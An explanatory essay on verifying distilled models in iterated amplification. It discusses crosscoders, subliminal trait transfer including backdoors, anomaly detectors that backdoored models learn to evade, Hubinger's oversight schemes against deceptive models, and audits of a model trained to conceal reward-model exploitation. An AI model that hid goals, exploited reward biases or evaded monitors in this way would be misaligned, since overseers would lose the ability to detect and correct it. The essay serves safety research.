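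Eight of the models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, predicted choices in familiar experiments almost equally well, with average errors between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, their errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. If these were eight candidates for H', we would have little reason from the transcripts to prefer one over another, even though they would act differently on new questions.

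Using any imitator in place of the overseer leads to this regress. We wanted to know whether X works like the overseer, and our only evidence was matching answers. If we compare X with H' instead, we need to know whether H' works like H, and again our only evidence is matching choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same objection to Centaur, arguing that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could seem equivalent if judged by outputs alone.

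The regress does leave a smaller problem than the original, because H' only has to choose sub-questions and combine answers. An imitator can also help researchers write down H's rule, which they need for the swap tests. Binz and colleagues give an example close to the choice between transit designs. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't, where people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

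Researchers could do this with H's transcripts. The resulting rule would still be a guess about how H decides, but they could read it, discuss it with H, and test it by editing a few sub-answers.

### The earlier version of X

The copies of X that answered the sub-questions are part of the overseer, and they have weights. Researchers call comparing two versions of a model "model diffing". It avoids most of the difficulty of matching parts of one network to parts of another, because a later version trained from an earlier one has the same layers and very similar features.

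A common tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a single list of features that has to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature has one output vector for the old model and another for the new one. Researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

R = ‖d_old‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

An R near 0.5 means both models use the feature. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, R is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model.

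Crosscoders tend to miss small changes between models, because only a limited number of features can be active at once and common, shared features do the most to reduce the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a second objective, predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and excluded those features from predicting the difference.

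They tried this on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each narrowly trained, for example to hold a false belief or keep a word secret. For each model, they took the three features that belonged most clearly to the new version, then added or subtracted them while the model ran. This reliably strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour across all the kinds of training they tested. A simpler method that uses activation differences without learning a list of features did about as well.

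Some of the differences a crosscoder finds between two models come from the crosscoder itself. In one study, features that seemed to belong to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check on artificial data, where the researchers knew which factors the two models shared. The same imbalance appeared with 1,024 features for 700 factors, but not with 4,096 features for 450. A crosscoder with too few features can apparently produce the imbalance by itself.

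Even a perfect diff would only show what changed between rounds. Suppose X can sum patterns with three stars, and after another round it can also sum patterns with four. The diff might reveal a new feature for large totals. But H's contribution was to add two halves, and X could have learned the larger patterns without learning to add halves.

In the wildcard task, a diff could reveal which split H used only if some sub-answers were wrong. If they were all correct, X would train on the same data whether H split on the first star or the last. With the same random choices during training, it would end up with the same weights, and a crosscoder would find the same new features. The same limit applies to any method of looking inside X. So even if X does split on the first star, it may not have learned that from H.

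Answers in prose leave much more room for traces of whoever wrote them, and some of those traces are hard to see.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from text unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give a teacher model the instruction "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any answer that refers to the trait, train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the copy about its favourite animal. After training, the copy is more likely to say cats.

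Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting weights. The teacher is the original model with a small change to its weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, its weights move partly in the same direction as that change. The researchers found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

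Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that they aren't, although they help a lot. The researchers trained many pairs of small language models and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
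|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These students trained on the teacher's text, as X trains on the overseer's answers. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

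Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones that kept only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice this pattern. The traits passed on can also be harmful. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, passed from teacher to student in the same way.

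None of these experiments put a person between teacher and student, so we can only infer what would happen with an overseer. H shares no weights with X, so the explanation from shared weights doesn't apply to text H writes from scratch, but it could apply to text H copies from the sub-answers. If H pastes two paragraphs by X into a recommendation about trams, the training data will include X's word choices as well as the facts. H can remove a claim that looks wrong, but the filters in these experiments removed every visible reference to the trait and the student still acquired it. A bare total in the wildcard sum is safer, because a correct answer leaves no choice about what to write.

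It also matters which model the designers start each round from. If they keep training the same X, it already has most of the traits of the copies that help H, so those copies have little left to pass on. If they start from a fresh copy of the original model, quirks from the last round could return through the overseer's answers, even though H never approved of them. H' is probably a bigger risk than H, because the obvious way to build it for realistic tasks is to train it from the same language model as X. It would then share X's starting weights and write every final answer.

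This is another reason to expect the earlier and later versions of X in our comparison to have similar internal features. They may share features because of their common weights and the traits that pass between them, regardless of how H used the sub-answers.

### The same model on questions the overseer has checked

Researchers can also compare the distilled model with itself. They check whether it answers a new question for the same reasons as it answers questions where the overseer has confirmed the answers. Paul Christiano, who led the 2018 work, described this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

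His example is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointing at it, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In ordinary cases, the model outputs a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there. It might output the same picture because it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras. A detector could raise an alarm when the reason changes, without anyone having to understand either reason in full.

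*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a simple version with models that answered by one rule when the prompt mentioned Alice and by another when it mentioned Bob. The researchers attached probes to every layer, recorded their outputs on easy questions for Alice, and measured how far each new case fell from that normal range. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. An overseer is in a similar position because it can check easy questions more reliably than hard ones. A later EleutherAI study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector and found that some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on all tasks.

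Another weakness of detectors that read activations is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid reading activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the error on each example. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both.

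Suppose a wildcard network adds S0 and S1 for most functions but has memorised the answer for one. A small change to the weights that do the adding will disturb the ordinary answers together and leave the memorised one alone, so we can detect the memorised answer by its low correlation with the others.

They tested this on language models with backdoors. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. On this model, four detectors that read activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761, and the new method scored 0.982. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a second model, which had learned to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the four detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910, and the new method scored 1.000.

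It did much worse when backdoors were rare in training. On image models with a backdoor in 0.1% of the training examples, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older method and 0.5 for doing nothing. The newer method also takes far more computation than reading activations once.

Planted backdoors are convenient to study, but a distilled model that drifts from the overseer's method may not contain a mechanism as separate as a backdoor. Sharkey and colleagues point out that detectors must tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, and that current methods for finding features show which features are active but not which mechanisms are. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported techniques that did well on small problems but had theoretical trouble with deceptive models, the case he and his colleagues cared about most. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's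 Research*, a later research agenda from the Alignment Research Center, still lists anomaly detection as an optional component.

The most serious limit for the overseer, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues state, is that researchers have to trust both the answers on the reference examples and the mechanism that produced them. (A few bad examples do limited harm, since performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.) The overseer has checked X's answers, but nobody has checked how X got them. If X splits on the last star for every trusted question and does the same for a new one, there is nothing unusual to detect. The network whose counter stops at 8 might also escape detection, because it uses the same counter whether it is right or wrong.

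### What a match would tell us about the overseer

Suppose H splits every pattern on the first star, but X has learned to split on the last. A useful reference should reveal this difference.

| X is compared with | Result in this case | What a match would tell us about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| H', working with copies of X | Mismatch | X takes the same steps as H', which are H's steps only as far as H' has copied them |
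| The earlier version of X | Probably a match | Almost nothing about how H used the sub-answers |
| X itself on checked questions | Match | X treats the new question like others whose answers the overseer accepted |

Only the imitator can contradict X here, because it asks for `00*1**` and `01*1**`. But those sub-questions are already in the transcript, so researchers could have found the mismatch without a stand-in. H' also lets them see what happens between reading the sub-answers and writing the final answer, but we have no evidence that a human H works like H' in that step. The 2018 set-up is the exception, since X's answers came from H' and a match would be a match with X's teacher.

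Anomaly detection may be more useful for extending the swap tests than for replacing them. Researchers could run the swaps, with all their controls, on the few hundred questions for which H has time to predict the results. Where X passes, they have some evidence about its mechanism as well as its answers, which a trusted set needs. They could then use those questions as the reference for detecting anomalies among thousands of others, most of which H will never see. They could spend H's remaining time on the questions that raise an alarm, since the earlier results may not hold there.

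## Can the overseer judge the mechanism instead of matching it?

Swap tests, stand-in networks and anomaly detection all compare the distilled model with something else. The overseer could instead look inside the model and judge whether the way it works is acceptable. H can examine X's weights and activations with interpretability tools and help from an earlier copy of X. X could then split the wildcard sum on any star, or not split it at all, as long as H finds nothing dangerous inside.

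### Knowing what the model knows

Christiano calls the basic requirement informed oversight. If the process inside the model that chooses its output has access to any information about how good a proposed action is, the overseer should be able to work out that information too.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short reference article, gives a more formal version. Suppose the model proposes an action y. Its true value to the overseer is U(y), but the overseer can only reward the model with an estimate, R(y). The estimate has to be efficient relative to the model, which means that the model has no information about which way the estimate is wrong. One way to write this is

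E[U(y) | what the model knows] = R(y)

If this holds, then earning the highest reward and doing the most good are the same thing, as far as the model can tell.

For example, suppose the overseer gives a tram plan 8 out of 10 and a bus plan 6. The model has learned from old maps that the ground under the tram route floods, and given that information, the tram plan deserves only 3. Training for high scores then favours proposing the tram, even though the model's information favours the bus. If the overseer could find this information in the model's activations, it would lower the tram's score to 3, and training would favour the bus too.

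Arbital warns that this is difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the model. In one of Christiano's early examples, an overseer wants original art but can't tell it from plagiarism. The model that made the picture has information about where it came from, while the overseer would have to search through every picture the model might have copied.

In imitative distillation, X learns to reproduce the overseer's answers instead of earning scores, so it has less to gain from a bad estimate. But the overseer still needs the information X has, because matching answers in training doesn't determine what X will do on other questions.

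Informed oversight also requires less than a full account of how the model works. In the wildcard sum, H would want to know the total that X has computed and whether X's output reports it, but wouldn't need to know which star X split on.

### Inspecting each new version

Hubinger describes two schemes that build inspection into iterated amplification. His Amp(M), a person with access to a model M, is the same thing as Amplify^H(X).

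The first is intermittent oversight. During training, a fixed copy of X, called the target model, helps H produce the answers that the current X learns from. The designers periodically replace this copy with a newer one, and H examines the newer one with the previous copy's help, looking for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. (A deceptive model gives the answers that training rewards because this serves some other goal, which it would act on later.) H can use interpretability tools and try inputs that might provoke a failure. If H finds a problem, the designers can fix it or start again.

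Repair takes less work if the designers have saved earlier versions of the model. Suppose the newest of 64 versions fails the inspection. H can inspect the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the first bad version, and so on. Six further inspections are enough to find it, provided the fault stays visible once it appears. The designers then retrain from the version just before it.

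AI companies already monitor models' behaviour in a similar way during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify the training. Those signs come from what the model does, whereas Hubinger's scheme also relies on looking inside it.

The scheme guarantees only that the overseer is at least as capable as any model that X has learned to imitate, because the overseer includes the target model. X may still overtake the overseer by finding a more compact way to do the same work. In the permutation task, for example, X might learn that an item returns to its starting place after every 7 applications of the rule. This fact would never come up in the overseer's own steps, so H would have to discover it from X's activations.

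Hubinger accepts this objection and adds that X has to achieve some compression of this kind, or the method would need too many resources to compete. He also points out that a stronger overseer could still miss a hidden goal, because hiding a goal may be easier than finding it. Whether it is easier probably depends on the tools.

Part of the reply is that the overseer doesn't have to prove a model is dangerous. H can start out uncertain and reject any model that isn't transparent enough for H to tell whether it is dangerous. Being hard to read then doesn't help X, but a harmless model may also fail inspection repeatedly, which could make training impractical.

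Another objection is that successive versions may fail together. The version helping H and the version under inspection share much of their training. If the newer one has concluded that deception would serve its goals, the older one might conclude the same while studying it. Hubinger answers that the older version was then already unsafe, since a little more thought or information was enough to make it deceptive. The overseer would also have to catch models that close to becoming deceptive, which he concedes could be quite difficult.

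H could instead get help from an unrelated model. This would make a joint failure less likely, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because an unrelated model might lack knowledge that X and its predecessor share.

Each version that passes inspection also helps to judge the next, so missing one deceptive model would make later inspections much less reliable, because the person would be relying on a deceptive assistant. If each of 20 inspections faced a deceptive model and had an independent 1% chance of missing it, at least one such model would pass about 18% of the time.

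### Training on the verdict

In intermittent oversight, H may find a problem only after it has developed. Hubinger's second scheme, relaxed adversarial training, tries to prevent this by training X both to imitate the overseer's answers and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that X will cause a catastrophe.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the model trains on those. But the adversary can't construct every input that might matter. For example, X may one day get a question about a transit system along with the news of 2040, which nobody can write today. Christiano's relaxation lets the adversary propose a pseudo-input, which describes a kind of input without giving an example.

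If α is the description, the penalty on X is

P(α(x)) · P(C(X, x) | α(x))

Here x is a question that X might receive in use, α(x) means that the question fits the description, and C(X, x) means that X behaves unacceptably on it. The overseer estimates both probabilities. If it estimates that 2% of questions will fit the description and that X has a 10% chance of behaving unacceptably on those, the penalty is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty, which steers it away from situations that will almost never occur.

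"Unacceptable" doesn't include honest mistakes. The wildcard network whose counter stops at 8 wouldn't be penalized for its wrong totals, because imitation training is meant to correct those. So a model could pass this check even if it is inaccurate and doesn't follow the overseer's procedure.

X may learn to satisfy the overseer without having the property the overseer wanted, because every verdict in training also teaches X what the overseer accepts. Hubinger calls this overfitting the oversight signal and warns that it could make the model's internals harder to read. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' example of a backdoored model trained to escape activation-based detectors shows that language models can learn this kind of thing.

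Hubinger's reply separates two problems. In the first, training happens to exploit a flaw in the check, as it might with any measure of success. In the second, the model actively tries to mislead the overseer. He argues that only the first problem arises if training starts with a harmless model and keeps steering it away from deception, and he thinks that problem is solvable. He supports this with argument rather than experiments. His argument also depends on the overseer checking for something simple enough to judge reliably.

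Relaxed adversarial training teaches X to pass the overseer's check, so a pass is more likely but is weaker evidence than under intermittent oversight. It also needs far more of the overseer's attention. Intermittent oversight doesn't teach X to pass, so X may never become transparent enough to do so.

The distillation method also matters. In a variant that Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, X learns to produce whatever answer the overseer rates highest, instead of imitating the overseer by predicting its answer. Rating an answer is usually easier than writing one, so this might train X faster. But unlike imitation, it directly rewards X for misleading H, and might encourage X to hide the evidence from inspection.

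### What should the overseer look for?

The overseer could look for deception itself, but Hubinger advises against it. Finding none would show only that the model isn't deceptive yet. Also, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. He suggests checking instead for a property, called an acceptability predicate, that would rule out deception and be easier to recognise.

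It helps to distinguish three statements about a model X:

- S(X): X is not catastrophic, for example because it isn't deceptive.
- A(X): X has the chosen property.
- O_A(X): the overseer thinks that X has the property.

A useful predicate has to meet two basic conditions for every X:

1. A(X) → S(X). Any model with the property is safe in this limited sense.
2. S(X) ∧ O_A(X) → A(X). If a model is not catastrophic and the overseer thinks it has the property, then it does.

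The second condition makes no promise about catastrophic models, because a deceptive model might fool the overseer. The next table lists what can happen.

| Not catastrophic (S)? | Has the property (A)? | Overseer accepts it (O_A)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The designers can use the model |
| Yes | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Yes | No | No | The overseer rejects a harmless model that lacks the property |
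| Yes | No | Yes | Condition 2 rules this out |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Condition 1 rules this out |
| No | No | No | Dangerous, and the overseer notices |
| No | No | Yes | Dangerous, and the overseer is fooled |

The basic conditions allow the last row, so they can't guarantee safety alone. Training also has to avoid reaching the last two rows. Hubinger therefore adds the buffer condition, under which no single training step may take X from the first row to either of the last two. To get there, X would have to pass through the second or third row, where it is still harmless but the overseer rejects it. Further training then has to push X away from the last two rows. Training must also start outside those two rows.

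The sixth row is off limits even though the overseer notices the problem there, because training a deceptive model to satisfy the overseer may remove the signs of deception and leave the deception in place. From outside, this would look the same as a successful repair.

The buffer also has to be wide enough that X can't cross it between inspections. If H inspects X only every 1,000 steps, crossing must take more than 1,000 steps, and large models may change a lot in relatively few steps. The starting model must also be harmless. A network with random weights probably is, but designers who start from a finished language model would have to establish that it is.

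The buffer consists of harmless models that the overseer rejects. If it is wide enough to include all the best models, the designers get a safe system that can't do much. The predicate therefore shouldn't be too specific. If it dictates exactly how a model must work, designers can never train a model that does better than they know how to specify, and there would be little point in using machine learning.

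This is also a reason not to make matching the overseer the test of acceptability. "Computes S0 and S1, then adds them" is a clear predicate, and swap tests can help check it. But a network that adds all sixteen values at once fails it, even though that network gives the right answer and does no harm. On realistic questions, a predicate like this would reject every model that uses a better method than H's.

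### A model that predicts the overseer

Hubinger's main candidate for the property is myopia. Hubinger defines a myopic model here as one that chooses its output by some fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. One such standard is how close the output is to what HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting one another, would answer.

A myopic model and a model that aims to make its future predictions more accurate can behave differently even in cases that look harmless. X learns to predict what H will write, and H writes after reading X's sub-answers. If X gives a detailed account of the tram's costs, H may write a long recommendation that is hard to predict. If X gives a blank reply, H will probably write something short and easy to predict. A model that aims to improve its future predictions might therefore return the blank. A myopic model would give the answer closest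 to what H would have said, which is also more useful.

Myopia should rule out deception because a deceptive model cooperates now to gain something later, and a myopic model gives no weight to what happens later. Myopia doesn't make the model good at its job or guarantee that HCH's answers are wise. If the model runs a search of its own, for example to find a good strategy for a hard question, the overseer would also have to check that whatever the search finds is myopic.

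In the version of myopia closest to copying the overseer, the model X predicts what HCH would answer and outputs that prediction. Researchers can then compare X with its own representation of the overseer instead of with H's internal states, which they can't read. That representation is somewhere in X's activations, if it exists at all.

Locating it would take some care, because in the wildcard sum the overseer's answer normally equals the correct total, so an activation that holds this number could represent either. Researchers would need cases where the two differ. If H habitually writes 10 for any total above 10, and X learns to do the same, X would output 10 for a function with a total of 13. But this wouldn't prove that X represents H, because training might have built the habit into X's way of adding.

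A better test would vary the overseer. Suppose X trained on transit recommendations written by two people and labeled by author. One person cares mostly about cost and the other about service. Researchers could look for activations that differ between the two labels on the same question, then swap them. If X uses a representation of the overseer, its recommendation should change to the other person's choice, while its answers to factual questions, such as which plan costs less, should stay the same. All the controls for swap tests would also apply. If X trained on only one person's answers, it might have no separate representation of that person to find.

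Even if researchers found such a representation and showed that it controlled the output, it could be wrong in several ways:

- It may represent the wrong thing. Training never includes an answer from HCH, only answers from H with a few calls to an imperfect model. X might represent what H writes when tired, or simply whatever text ends up in the training data. These agree with H's considered answer on most training questions but might not agree elsewhere.
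- It may be inaccurate on unfamiliar questions. X could sincerely predict that HCH would choose the tram when HCH would choose the bus. Nothing in X's activations would reveal this error, since the correct answer isn't there to compare with. H would have to work through the question.
- X may use it only some of the time. A pass on ordinary questions doesn't show that the same representation controls the output on rare ones.

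A network may also have no representation of the overseer because it doesn't need one. The network that adds up all sixteen values chooses its output by a fixed standard, so it is myopic in the broad sense, but it isn't predicting anybody. The overseer would have to reject it under the strict version of myopia but would accept it under the broad version. Showing that a network is myopic in the broad sense therefore wouldn't show that it copies the overseer. It isn't yet clear how to define the broad version in terms of a network's internals, or whether an algorithm could check it without a person's judgement.

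### How well inspection works now

The best recent evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text that a person can read. It consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average squared error:

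L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. An explanation that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to recover, so training favours informative explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its guesses are perfect. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage in which both networks learned from summaries of text. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

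Two networks trained together might develop a private code that looks like ordinary prose. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model contribute to an output, supported this. An overseer would similarly like to know whether X used the sub-answers in front of it or already had an answer.

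But the NLA alone didn't show where the answer came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs describe what an activation encodes at one point. They say NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model implements. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a similar tool rarely identified causes. So an NLA might show that a wildcard network has computed 2 somewhere, but not whether it did so by adding S0 and S1.

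The explanations also contain false statements. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, and many of the specific ones were wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several nearby words. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

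The researchers also tested NLAs in a full audit, the test here that most resembles an overseer's inspection. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the motive behind the model's odd behaviour by questioning it and examining its internals.

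In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs but no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but an overseer that misses the motive in more than five out of six audits falls far short of what Hubinger's schemes need. The auditor also had the advantage of being a newer and more capable model than its target, whereas in intermittent oversight the model under inspection is newer than the one helping H.

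Running more audits might help. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, at least one of 20 would find it about 94% of the time. But they would all study the same model with the same tools, so their failures probably wouldn't be independent. In a real inspection, H would also have to work out which of the 20 reports were right.

The results also depended on which layer the agents read. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network included the idea of reward-model bias, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An overseer checking for myopia wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. If the explanations never mentioned long-term goals, the model might have none, or the NLA might be reading the wrong layer.

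Compute requirements affect the choice between the two schemes. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of explanation. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. So for now, NLAs are better suited to occasional inspections of selected passages than to relaxed adversarial training, which needs a verdict throughout.

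Anthropic's interpretability team has moved further in this direction. It used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason Lindsey gives is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

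This shift makes it more likely that an overseer will judge a distilled model's mechanism than match it, because a full match would require a complete account of the network, and fewer people at these companies are now working on one. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. But Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and both of Hubinger's schemes rely on inspection as the main protection against a deceptive model.
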